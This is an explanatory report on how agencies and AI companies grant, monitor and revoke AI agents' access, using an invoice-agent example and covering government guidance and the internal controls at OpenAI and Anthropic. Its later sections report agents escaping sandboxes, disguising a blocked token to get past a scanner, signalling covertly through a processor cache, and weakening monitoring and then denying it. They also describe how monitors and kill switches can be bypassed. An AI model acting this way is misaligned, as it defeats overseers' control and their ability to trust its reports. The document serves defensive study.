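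A rate limit helps just as much. An invoice agent that makes 500 calls in an eight-hour day averages about one a minute. If the ledger accepted at most two a minute, four hours of unwanted access would allow 480 calls instead of 28,800.

None of these measures shortens the time before somebody notices a problem. If an agent making two calls a second starts misbehaving at 5 p.m. and a clerk discovers it at 9 a.m., it could already have made 115,200 calls. Cutting the token's life from an hour to five minutes would reduce the worst-case total from 122,400 to 115,800, about 5 per cent. An office that has short tokens but nobody watching at night would gain more from an automatic alert than from shortening them further.

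### Agents whose owner has left

An agent with its own identity keeps running after its owner leaves, unlike a bot on a borrowed login. If nobody takes over, the agent is orphaned. Its credentials still work, but no one reads its alerts or knows whether anyone needs what it produces.

GSA's yearly signatures would eventually reveal that a sponsor had left, but a sponsor who resigned the day after signing might not be missed for almost twelve months. GSA also tells sponsors to appoint a backup custodian, which covers the more common case of a custodian changing jobs. Neither rule works unless someone follows up on the missing signature, and GSA's delays in removing access from retired bots suggest that people often fail to follow up.

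An organisation could find orphaned agents, those without a current sponsor, by linking its agent registry to its staff records. When a sponsor's employment ended, the agent's credentials would expire 30 days later unless another manager accepted responsibility for the agent. This would be more reliable than looking only for inactive agents, because an orphaned agent may be busy every day, while an agent that prepares the year-end accounts can be idle for eleven months and still have a sponsor.

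GSA's playbook gives no count of orphaned workers. Two of the 14 bots that the Department of Housing and Urban Development reported were abandoned, which is an independent figure for a similar problem, but it covers only one small programme of scripted bots.

### Stopping partway through a task

If ap-entry-01 stops, a clerk can tell which step comes next from its script and its last log entry. An agent, by contrast, may stop after paying three of five suppliers, promising a fourth by email that its money will arrive on Friday, and putting the fifth invoice on hold pending a reply. A clerk who takes over has to work all this out from the log.

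The office can prepare its systems so that stopping an agent is less disruptive. If each payment has a unique reference, the bank or ledger can refuse a duplicate when a clerk or a second agent repeats it. The software can also hold outgoing emails and payments until it has checked the whole batch. This lets staff cancel anything still waiting, though suppliers may be paid later. Shah and Kathrotia cite research in which holding back external actions this way reduced irreversible mistakes.

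Staff also need more than one way to stop the agent. If it is slow or making mistakes, they can tell it to finish the current payment and then pause. If someone has hijacked it, they should cut it off at once, even if that leaves payments unfinished. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends systems that keep some functions when others fail, so a worried manager might remove the agent's right to make payments but let it continue to draft invoices. GSA requires a manual alternative while a digital worker is suspended.

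Restoring yesterday's files doesn't fully undo an abandoned run. Old steps can remain in the agent's history or memory, and the server that runs the model may keep working data from them. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests on seven families of open models in which such leftover data changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the request no longer contained the abandoned text. Rebuilding the stored data fixed every case, so the office should restart the agent in a fresh session before giving it the remaining invoices.

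## What do governments ask for before an agent gets access?

A US agency that wants to use an agent must approve it under the rules it already applies to other systems. Governments have published a lot about agents since the start of 2026, but most of it is either advisory or still in draft.

### Fitting an agent into an ATO

An authority to operate (ATO) covers a system, not a model or an account, so whether an agent needs its own ATO depends on where the agency draws the system's boundary. If the accounts office buys a new platform for running agents, the platform would need an ATO because, like a bot platform, it will process and store agency data. If the office adds the invoice agent to a platform that already has an ATO, that ATO could cover the agent after a smaller review. GSA's exception process for bots that use machine learning is one example of such a review, though GSA designed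 it around a fixed workflow, which an agent doesn't have. If the agent sends invoices to a model that a supplier hosts, the agency is also using a cloud service, so FedRAMP's terms apply.

The ledger also has an ATO, and the official who granted it accepted the risk of a ledger used by clerks and one scripted bot. Adding an agent that can edit supplier records may be a significant enough change to need a new assessment. Reviewers could easily miss this, since none of the 16 security plans that GSA's auditors read had properly listed the bots using the system.

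Memorandum M-19-17 also binds agencies that use agents, and an agent that signs in as Ruth would not meet its requirement for a distinguishable identity. However, its clause on software identities doesn't cover which permissions an agent may have or which of its actions need a person's approval. The memorandum also exempts national security systems, which include many of the Defense Department's most sensitive systems.

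### The advice of six cyber agencies

The most detailed government advice is guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May. Organisations are not required to follow it. It describes five kinds of risk, which the table applies to the invoice agent.

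| Kind of risk | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than it needs, or someone impersonates it | An agent that only drafts invoices can also change bank details |
| Design and configuration | The set-up is insecure, for instance because the system checks permissions only at start-up | The agent keeps paying suppliers for Omar after he loses his payment rights |
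| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in a harmful way, misleads people or follows an attacker | It splits one invoice into nine to avoid approval |
| Structural | A fault spreads between connected agents and tools | A contract agent makes up a price, and the invoice agent disputes a correct bill |
| Accountability | Nobody can tell which decision caused the result | Four agents contributed to a wrong payment, and each kept a separate log |

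In the Directorate's procurement scenario, an organisation gives its procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts to "reduce friction". Other agents gradually come to trust whatever it produces. An attacker who takes over a minor tool connected to the procurement agent ends up approving payments. The tool was low-risk by itself, and the danger came from what the agent could do, so a reviewer who rated each component separately would probably have passed the tool.

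In the example of structural risk, a small flaw, with no attacker involved at first, makes several agents keep replanning and handing each other vague tasks until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then make up results, which others accept as true, and one agent picks a malicious tool that compromises another. The Directorate recommends looking for such problems with System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which studies how components interact instead of looking for one faulty part. An accounts office that followed this advice would review its invoice agent and contract agent together.

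### What the advice means for credentials and monitoring

The Directorate wants each agent to have its own keys and an entry in a registry, and to receive credentials for high-impact actions only when it needs them. The invoice agent would have no payment credential until Omar approved a payment, and that credential would expire once the job was complete. An intruder who took over the agent overnight would therefore have no credential for making payments. The agent would also have to supply fresh cryptographic proof of its identity before every privileged call, and any delegation to another agent would need an expiry time and a record of who granted it.

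The Directorate also asks for attestation, in which an agent proves that it is running the expected, unmodified code. This would expose a tampered program but, like SPIRE's check, would not detect a planted instruction.

A less convincing recommendation is to give agents trust scores and lower them after unusual behaviour. An agent that had entered invoices correctly for a year would presumably have a high score, and an attacker who hijacked it would benefit from that score until its behaviour looked unusual. The Directorate itself warns that detection tools tuned to normal behaviour can miss an impostor.

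On monitoring, it recommends that operators record the agent's tool calls, memory, reasoning and decisions as well as its inputs and outputs. Before the agent acts, software should compare its current goal with the one the organisation approved. Several independent monitors should also check the agent's reports against system logs. Dai and colleagues' comparison of two separate logs supports the last recommendation.

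Some of the advice would be hard to follow as written. The Directorate gives "network egress" (traffic leaving the organisation's network) as an example of an action that should wait for human approval. If the invoice agent looked up suppliers on the web a hundred times a day, Omar would get a hundred approval requests and soon stop reading them. An administrator could instead approve a short list of sites in advance and have the agent ask only about others.

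### Are agents only for low-risk work?

The Directorate's most restrictive recommendation is to "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". It also suggests that organisations first consider whether a repetitive task needs an agent, or needs doing at all. For example, an accounts office could have suppliers enter their invoices in a web form and process them with a script instead of a model.

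But agencies are pursuing riskier uses. According to the same guidance, agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence and support mission-critical work. Booth and colleagues suggest that NIST study three possible uses, which are helping staff with everyday tasks such as managing calendars, analysing security information and acting on it, and developing and deploying software. They acknowledge that the security use is riskier because the data is sensitive. Deploying software to a live system isn't low-risk either, as the AWS outage showed. FedScoop reports that in September NIST's cybersecurity centre outlined a demonstration for agents in software development, and that the Social Security Administration had asked industry for ideas on an AI strategy that includes agents.

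The Directorate isn't entirely consistent about this limit. In its conclusion, it advises organisations to deploy agents gradually, "beginning with clearly defined low risk tasks", which implies that riskier tasks may follow. It also recommends that both a person and several agents approve high-stakes actions, a rule that would be unnecessary if agents never did high-stakes work. The most sensible reading is that low-risk work is the limit for now, and that an organisation needs evidence from that work before it goes further. This fits the Directorate's recommendation to increase access and autonomy in phases, with continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or withdraw them.

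The guidance also sets no threshold for "low-risk". An agent that drafts invoices from companies would probably qualify, since a clerk can delete a draft. If the invoices show sole traders' home addresses, GSA's scoring would rate the agent High, even though its actions are just as easy to undo. An agency that adopts the Directorate's limit should decide beforehand whether sensitive data rules out a task even if the agent's actions can be undone.

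### NIST's work on agents

NIST's project names changed in the autumn of 2026, after an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". NIST left its earlier documents unchanged, so the same project can appear under two names.

On 17 February, NIST launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* lists its three priorities: industry-led standards, open-source protocols developed by their users, and research on agents' security and identity. Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*, a legal commentary, describes the planned guidelines as voluntary, so its claim that the launch turned the risk from agents into a "regulatory compliance obligation" goes too far. Its prediction that the guidelines could become standards in practice is more plausible,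 because buyers and regulators often copy what NIST publishes.

Booth and colleagues' concept paper on agent identity came out twelve days before the launch. It is a draft consisting mostly of questions, such as how an agent could convey what it intends to do and how to tie its identity to the person who approves its actions. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the draft drew more than 600 formal responses, which shows strong interest in the problem but not agreement on a solution.

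The work belongs to NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* shows that in mid-November the project was still inviting comments and had published a summary of the responses, but had not yet produced a draft project description. The centre plans to finish with a practice guide that includes working examples and build details. Until then, agencies have little from NIST that they can copy directly into an agent's design.

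NIST has been more definite about what agencies should avoid. In *Back to the Future*, a NIST blog post from August, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo criticise early users of agents for sharing people's credentials with them, giving them long-lived keys and broad access, and running them under local user accounts. They suggest binding each access token to a cryptographic key, so that a thief with only the token can't use it. They also warn against asking people to approve too much. An agent that can ask its user questions might ask for a password, which would let it impersonate the user.

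In October, NIST published ten principles for systems that manage agents' identities, which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and a person should become involved as the stakes rise. Organisations should keep what the agent may do separate from what it decides to try, so that a planted instruction can't expand its permissions. The agent's actions should go into a tamper-evident record that the agent can't change.

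NIST expects organisations to apply the ten tenets according to the risk posed by what the agent does, where it runs and what it can reach. It acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet, so an agency that insisted on all ten before approving an agent might never approve one.

### Overlays for agents

NIST's project on control overlays for AI systems is the NIST project most likely to affect authorizations to operate (ATOs), but it is also among the least finished. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes an overlay as a complete set of controls and extra guidance, adapted from one of the standard sets in NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53. A reviewer could use an overlay for agents to determine what least privilege requires when nobody can list the agent's steps in advance.

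In August 2025, NIST proposed overlays for five uses: generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* shows that by early December 2026 NIST had posted draft content only for predictive AI. That category would include a model that estimates which invoices are likely to be fraudulent, but not an agent that pays invoices.

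NIST's draft *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026) assumes that the organisation already has the controls for a system rated moderate, although NIST invited other suggestions. If the agent overlays made the same assumption, an office running its agent on a system rated low would have to add those controls before using the overlay.

A finished overlay wouldn't bind anyone by itself either, but an agency could require it for every agent's authorization to operate, and reviewers could use it without learning a new framework. Until NIST publishes one, reviewers have to work out how each existing control applies to an agent, and two agencies could approve the same product on quite different terms.

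### Practices written for AI laboratories

On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while training or testing agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* calls this the first government effort to inform developers and users of agents about reducing the risks, but the six agencies had published their guidance five months earlier.

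The October practices take a stricter view than the May guidance of what agents might do. They tell operators to expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in the set-up frequently. Agents should reach the network only through a monitored gateway with a strict list of permitted destinations, and operators should be able to block or terminate agents quickly. Senior leaders should be satisfied with the level of risk before training, testing or deployment starts.

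The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that operators should have a shutdown policy that covers failures of the monitoring itself. Before restarting the agents, they should confirm that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work. In July, OpenAI's agents were back on the internet within a day of their restart, even though OpenAI had already blocked the flaws it knew about. The check would therefore need to include attempts to find new routes out.

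The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's policies or controls. If the invoice agent split a payment to avoid approval, that could be a control incident. The agencies count an attacker's instructions as instructions, so it would not be a control incident if the agent changed a supplier's bank details because of text hidden in a PDF.

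TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, criticises the exclusion of prompt injection. It also points out that the monitoring practices cover the model, the software around it, the machine and the network, but not the tokens and permissions through which a deployed agent acts. This second criticism matters more to an accounts office, which may see an agent's activity only through sign-in and ledger records, whereas a prompt injection attack on the ledger would still be an ordinary cybersecurity incident. But an office that based its whole response plan on the October definition would leave out prompt injection, one of its most likely problems.

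### The demands side by side

| Source | Own identity | Named owner | Approval | Logging | Off switch | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATO procedure | Depends on the system's controls | System owner | Official accepts the risk before use | Depends on the system's controls | Depends on the system's controls | Binds US agencies |
| M-19-17 | Yes | Not specified | Not specified | Identity must be auditable | Agency can revoke credentials | Binds US agencies, except on national security systems |
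| GSA's digital worker playbook | Yes, though optional at Low | Sponsor and custodian | Agency documents the need | Custodian monitors inputs and outputs | Staff can halt the worker at once | Guidance |
| Six agencies, May 2026 | Yes, with its own keys | Policy assigns risk ownership | Person approves high-impact actions | Tool calls, memory, reasoning and decisions | People can interrupt a task | Advice |
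| NIST's tenets, October 2026 | Yes | Traceable to whoever launched the agent | Person involved as stakes rise | Tamper-evident record | Access is revocable | Guidance |
| Practices for training and testing, October 2026 | Not among the layers to monitor | Senior leaders judge the risk | Leaders approve each start and restart | Operators test logs before a restart | Operators can terminate agents quickly | Voluntary |

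The two binding sources are the least specific about agents. Neither requires a person to approve a payment or sets a time limit for stopping an agent. However, an authorising official could make parts of the advice conditions of their agency's approval without waiting for a new rule. For example, the official could refuse to sign the invoice agent's ATO until the plan names a sponsor, lists the actions that need Omar's approval, and includes the results of a shutdown test.

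### Agents that never ask for access

Most of these demands apply to organisations that build or run agents. They are much less help to an organisation when someone else's agent enters its systems. The TechRadar article says that four AI laboratories disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October, and that roughly half reached an outside party. None of the affected organisations it lists was training or testing an agent at the time.

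The May guidance has the same limitation, because the Directorate wrote its recommendations for developers, vendors and operators of agents. Seven weeks after it was published, an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal. Services Australia could have followed every recommendation about its own agents and still had the same flaw in its public website. Booth and colleagues also deferred agents from untrusted outside sources to a possible later stage of NIST's project.

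Fisher and Galluzzo acknowledge in NIST's August post that an agent may be hard to distinguish from a person on a service open to the public, especially if the person has shared a password with the agent. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops sign-in standards, is looking at ways to give agents their own authenticators tied to a user's identity, but that work is at an early stage.

A system's owner can already set enforceable terms for agents that apply for an account, as the Office of Personnel Management does for other agencies' bots in its hiring system. Those terms would work equally well for an AI agent whose operator signed the form, but they would not stop an agent that found a flaw in the public site. The owner therefore also has to fix such flaws and watch its logs for unusual behavior by people or software.

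## How do AI laboratories and companies grant access to their own agents?

OpenAI and Anthropic both let agents work on company code and infrastructure. During 2026, both companies reduced agents' default access and made more use of other models to monitor the agents. Most of the evidence comes from the companies. When OpenAI let outsiders inspect its monitoring, the outsiders found ways around it.

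### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models had usually stopped when a sandbox blocked them, but this one often looked for a way around the restriction. In one internal test, it had to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post the results only on Slack, but the public benchmark's instructions called for a submission on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, spending an hour finding a flaw in the sandbox and then publishing its results. The effect was much like a prompt injection, although nobody had planted the instructions.

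In another task, the model tried to recover other systems' private answers from the scoring software. A scanner detected an access token and blocked the attempt. The model then split the token in two, disguised the pieces and rejoined them when its program ran. Each step could look acceptable if checked on its own.

OpenAI paused access to the model, turned these failures into new tests, and trained it to remember its instructions over long tasks. It also added a monitor that reads the whole session so far and can pause it and alert the user, who may let the model continue if the alarm seems false. This arrangement is weak because the person judging the alarm also wants the task finished, and people readily approve agents' requests.

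To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated all the misses as low in severity. In one miss, the model issued a command to kill every process it was allowed to kill on its machine, but the command timed out. In another, it explored its user's other machines and tried but failed to enter some belonging to other employees. Luck and existing permissions seem to have kept the severity low in these two cases.

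OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. It published this account on 20 July, the day it began to contain the agents that had attacked Hugging Face. Those agents had been working in security tests, not in the staff use that the post describes.

### What OpenAI's agents can reach

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into three stages. A model needs a safety review before it can move to the next stage.

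| Stage | What agents can reach | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Code tools, browsers and stored web pages, but not the live internet | Sandboxes, virtual machines, a closed network and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | The wider internet, Slack, code and internal infrastructure, if an employee allows it | The model's training, system controls and monitoring |
| External deployment | Whatever the customer connects | The model's training, system controls and, for some products, monitoring |

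At OpenAI, two decisions can widen an agent's access. First, the company decides whether a model may leave the research stage. Its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, may review that decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the panel only recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can approve or reject them. Individual employees then decide how much of the company's systems to open to the agents they use, and OpenAI acknowledges that the risk rises at this point.

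Employees' own access therefore matters. Five people told Reuters that staff had warned OpenAI's executives and board about security problems, including overly broad access to internal documents, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*. Much of the company's code was in one shared repository, where anyone with access could read technical details of projects unrelated to their work. Few employees would read it all, but an agent can search it quickly. OpenAI replied that it keeps its most sensitive projects in separate, restricted systems, and that the repository doesn't contain its models' parameters.

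OpenAI has been much stricter about training. After a model in training got past its network restrictions in September, the company restarted frontier training on 1 October without live internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI built an "offline world" of stored web pages so agents can practise browsing without accessing real sites.

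OpenAI made the change after testing earlier restrictions. Following the Hugging Face attack, it had reduced the connections out of its training systems but kept some for logging, metrics and authentication. When it set agents to look for weaknesses, they gained limited internet access through flaws in almost all of these services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Agents also found a way to send each other messages by manipulating a processor's cache, its small store of recently used data, and timing how long the data took to load. A list of permissions wouldn't normally mention a processor's cache, so OpenAI added checks for attempts to collaborate.

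### How OpenAI monitors its agents

By late October, OpenAI was checking internal use of Codex, its coding agent, in three steps. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* explains that a model first reviews the agent's recent messages, reasoning and tool calls at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises earlier work to save space. If the reviewer flags something, a second agent investigates and can run code in an isolated environment to test the evidence. A third step compares the agent's records with network logs and other evidence from outside the conversation, then decides whether to alert a person. High-priority alerts typically reach staff within 15 minutes.

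An agent can do a lot before its turn ends. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. This would shorten long gaps between checks but would still be far too slow to prevent a deletion like the one at PocketOS.

OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face attack through the new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the real break-in. Because the designers already knew about the attack when they built the system, the replay is weaker evidence than a test on an unfamiliar incident.

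OpenAI estimates that its monitoring system adds 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The company also removed some standing privileges and vulnerable shared services, and reported that the tighter security significantly delayed its research.

Agents that write a company's software may also be able to change its monitoring. On 3 October, an OpenAI agent suppressed automatic security alerts because it thought an instruction not to send Slack messages applied to them. Three days later, another agent removed a safety monitor while copying code, then wrongly denied it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports OpenAI's statement that both agents "interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken"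 the monitoring. OpenAI said it was making the monitoring harder for models to disable. Separation of duties is a stronger safeguard, because an agent with no right to edit the monitor can't weaken it even if it misreads an instruction.

### From registration to shutdown in Control Room

In the September incident, OpenAI's monitoring flagged the model's internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and staff weren't sure whether they should stop it. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

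In November, OpenAI announced a central system called Control Room for such cases. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it handles a research job.

1. **Registration.** A researcher starts the job, and its software requests a unique number from Control Room.
2. **Approval.** If the job involves agents, the researcher must link it to an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe enough to run.
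3. **Permission.** Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends its number to the software that runs the model. That software asks Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. **Removal.** A monitor or a researcher tells Control Room to end the job. Control Room then refuses all further requests under that number.

The last step takes up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores earlier answers to cope with the volume of requests. At two calls a second, an agent could make 70 more calls in that time, compared with 18,000 in two and a half hours. If Control Room fails, every request is refused, so a fault would also stop legitimate research.

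Control Room doesn't rely on the job's own code to carry out a shutdown. However, CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the underlying process may keep running without the model. A script the agent had already started could therefore keep deleting files until staff stopped it.

### Anthropic's 30,000 agents

In April 2026, before its own incidents came to light, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to restrict access, partly because the company had too many internal agents for its older methods of control. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data. It blocked outgoing network traffic by default and required internal services to verify each other's identity. The company also moved about 150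 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and paused most new features.

Anthropic runs its most autonomous internal agents in a sandbox or under the automated approval that Claude Code uses. Software reviews changes to infrastructure code before they take effect. An employee can still run an agent with weaker protection by accident, and in August Anthropic was building controls to prevent this.

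About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that a monitor screened every action there before it ran. In one month, the monitor analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total. If people had spent 20 seconds on each decision, Anthropic would have needed roughly 35,000 full-time reviewers.

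A second system examines the agents' work afterwards. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reach a person. Human oversight at this scale depends on the software selecting the right cases. The figures don't show how many harmful actions the first monitor missed, or how many of the 21,000 blocks were mistakes.

The April effort left out security tests, especially those that other organisations ran for Anthropic. The company had usually reviewed only a sample of the test records afterwards, which helps explain why the first break-in went unnoticed for about three months. US Rep. Casar's office wrote in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits of the models also gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

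Anthropic's internal tests have since gained a classifier that blocks an escape attempt before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers of models with reduced safeguards must now keep the model's access keys outside the sandbox and confirm that each task can be solved. They must also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as facts, such as "you do not have internet access". If someone leaves a connection open, the instruction still applies, but the factual statement becomes false and may lead the model to think that everything it sees is simulated.

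### What outsiders have checked

METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August for a pilot review of its monitoring, separate from their investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The researchers found an exploit that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored and a potential way for Codex agents to bypass restrictions and act with their users' full permissions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information.

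| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's monitoring had serious gaps in July | METR and Redwood inspected it |
| OpenAI has patched the gaps in its production safeguards | OpenAI's statement, which the reviewers had not verified |
| The new monitoring would have caught the Hugging Face attack early | OpenAI's own replay |
| Control Room stops a model's output within 35 seconds | OpenAI's statement, with no independent results |
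| Anthropic screens every agent action on its main platform | Anthropic's own figures |
| Anthropic has found the causes of its incidents | Anthropic's analysis; in August it was planning a review with METR |

The review covered the system as of 21 July or earlier, so it reveals little about the version OpenAI described in October. It does show that reviewers with inside access can find flaws that a company's own description leaves out. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its employees. How much the public learns will depend partly on whether those evaluators can publish without the company's consent.

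### What an ordinary company can use

Most companies can't build a Control Room, but many already have a corporate directory, which holds staff accounts and groups and signs people in to other applications. In 2024, OpenAI used Microsoft's directory, Azure Entra ID, to manage sign-in and authorisation for its research systems, and required several people to approve access to sensitive resources, according to MPost's *OpenAI Unveils Research Infrastructure Architecture For Secure Training Of Advanced AI Models* (2024).

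The accounts office could manage its invoice agent in a similar way. An administrator would record the head of accounts as the owner of the agent's account and add the account to a group that can read invoices and create drafts. Removing the account from the group would end that access.

Groups make granting access quick, but they can also widen an agent's access without anyone intending it. If an agent is in the invoice group and a manager later gives that group access to a payroll folder so that two clerks can use it, the agent gets access too. A separate group for agents would avoid this.

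The directory controls which systems the agent can enter, while the model's supplier may offer some monitoring of what the agent does there. OpenAI has adapted its internal monitoring for some customers of its most capable models. Where the product supports it, the monitoring system can pause a conversation and show the user why, and a business can have alerts sent to its own security team. Unlike the internal version, it doesn't routinely pass cases to OpenAI's staff, so a business that turns on alerts needs someone to read them.

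Many companies already face these choices. In a survey by Anthropic, 57 per cent of organisations said they used agents for multi-stage work, and 16 per cent used them for processes that spanned several teams. Anthropic sells agents, so it benefits if their use looks normal. The figures measure adoption, not how organisations control their agents' access, so they would include a company whose agents all used one employee's login.

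### How much access is worth giving?

The argument for broad access is that agents work better when they can find what they need. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, a test in which a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. The success rate rose from roughly 20 per cent in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. Without the code and data, an agent couldn't attempt the task. In a company, a missing permission can likewise stop an agent's work until somebody grants it.

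Anthropic also reports that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. That figure measures the agents' share of the work, not how much more the company achieves. According to The Decoder, human review of code has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic, so giving agents still more access might only increase the amount of code waiting for review.

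The security argument against broad access is that it increases the harm from every kind of failure, including some that are hard to detect. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* warns that a malicious employee could turn an internal model against the company, or that a model could quietly falsify experimental results. The falsification is hypothetical, but an agent would need only ordinary write access to the research code to do it.

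The two arguments often concern different permissions. In OpenAI's training test, the model found a real improvement, and at least six later record-setting entries to the public benchmark cited its submission. The model needed code and computing power to find the improvement, but it didn't need a way to reach GitHub, since OpenAI had asked for the results on Slack. Similarly, OpenAI's stored copy of the web lets an agent learn to browse without being able to affect a live site.

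Broad read access is also risky, especially where confidential material is stored with ordinary files. Court documents allege that an OpenAI engineer arrested in October used an internal AI tool to look for information about executives' travel. A sensible default is to let an agent read the ordinary records it may need, keep sensitive ones in a separate store, and require the agent to ask before it changes anything important or connects to a new network. The invoice agent could then search purchase orders and past invoices freely, and the office would lose little by blocking its access to payroll and the open web.
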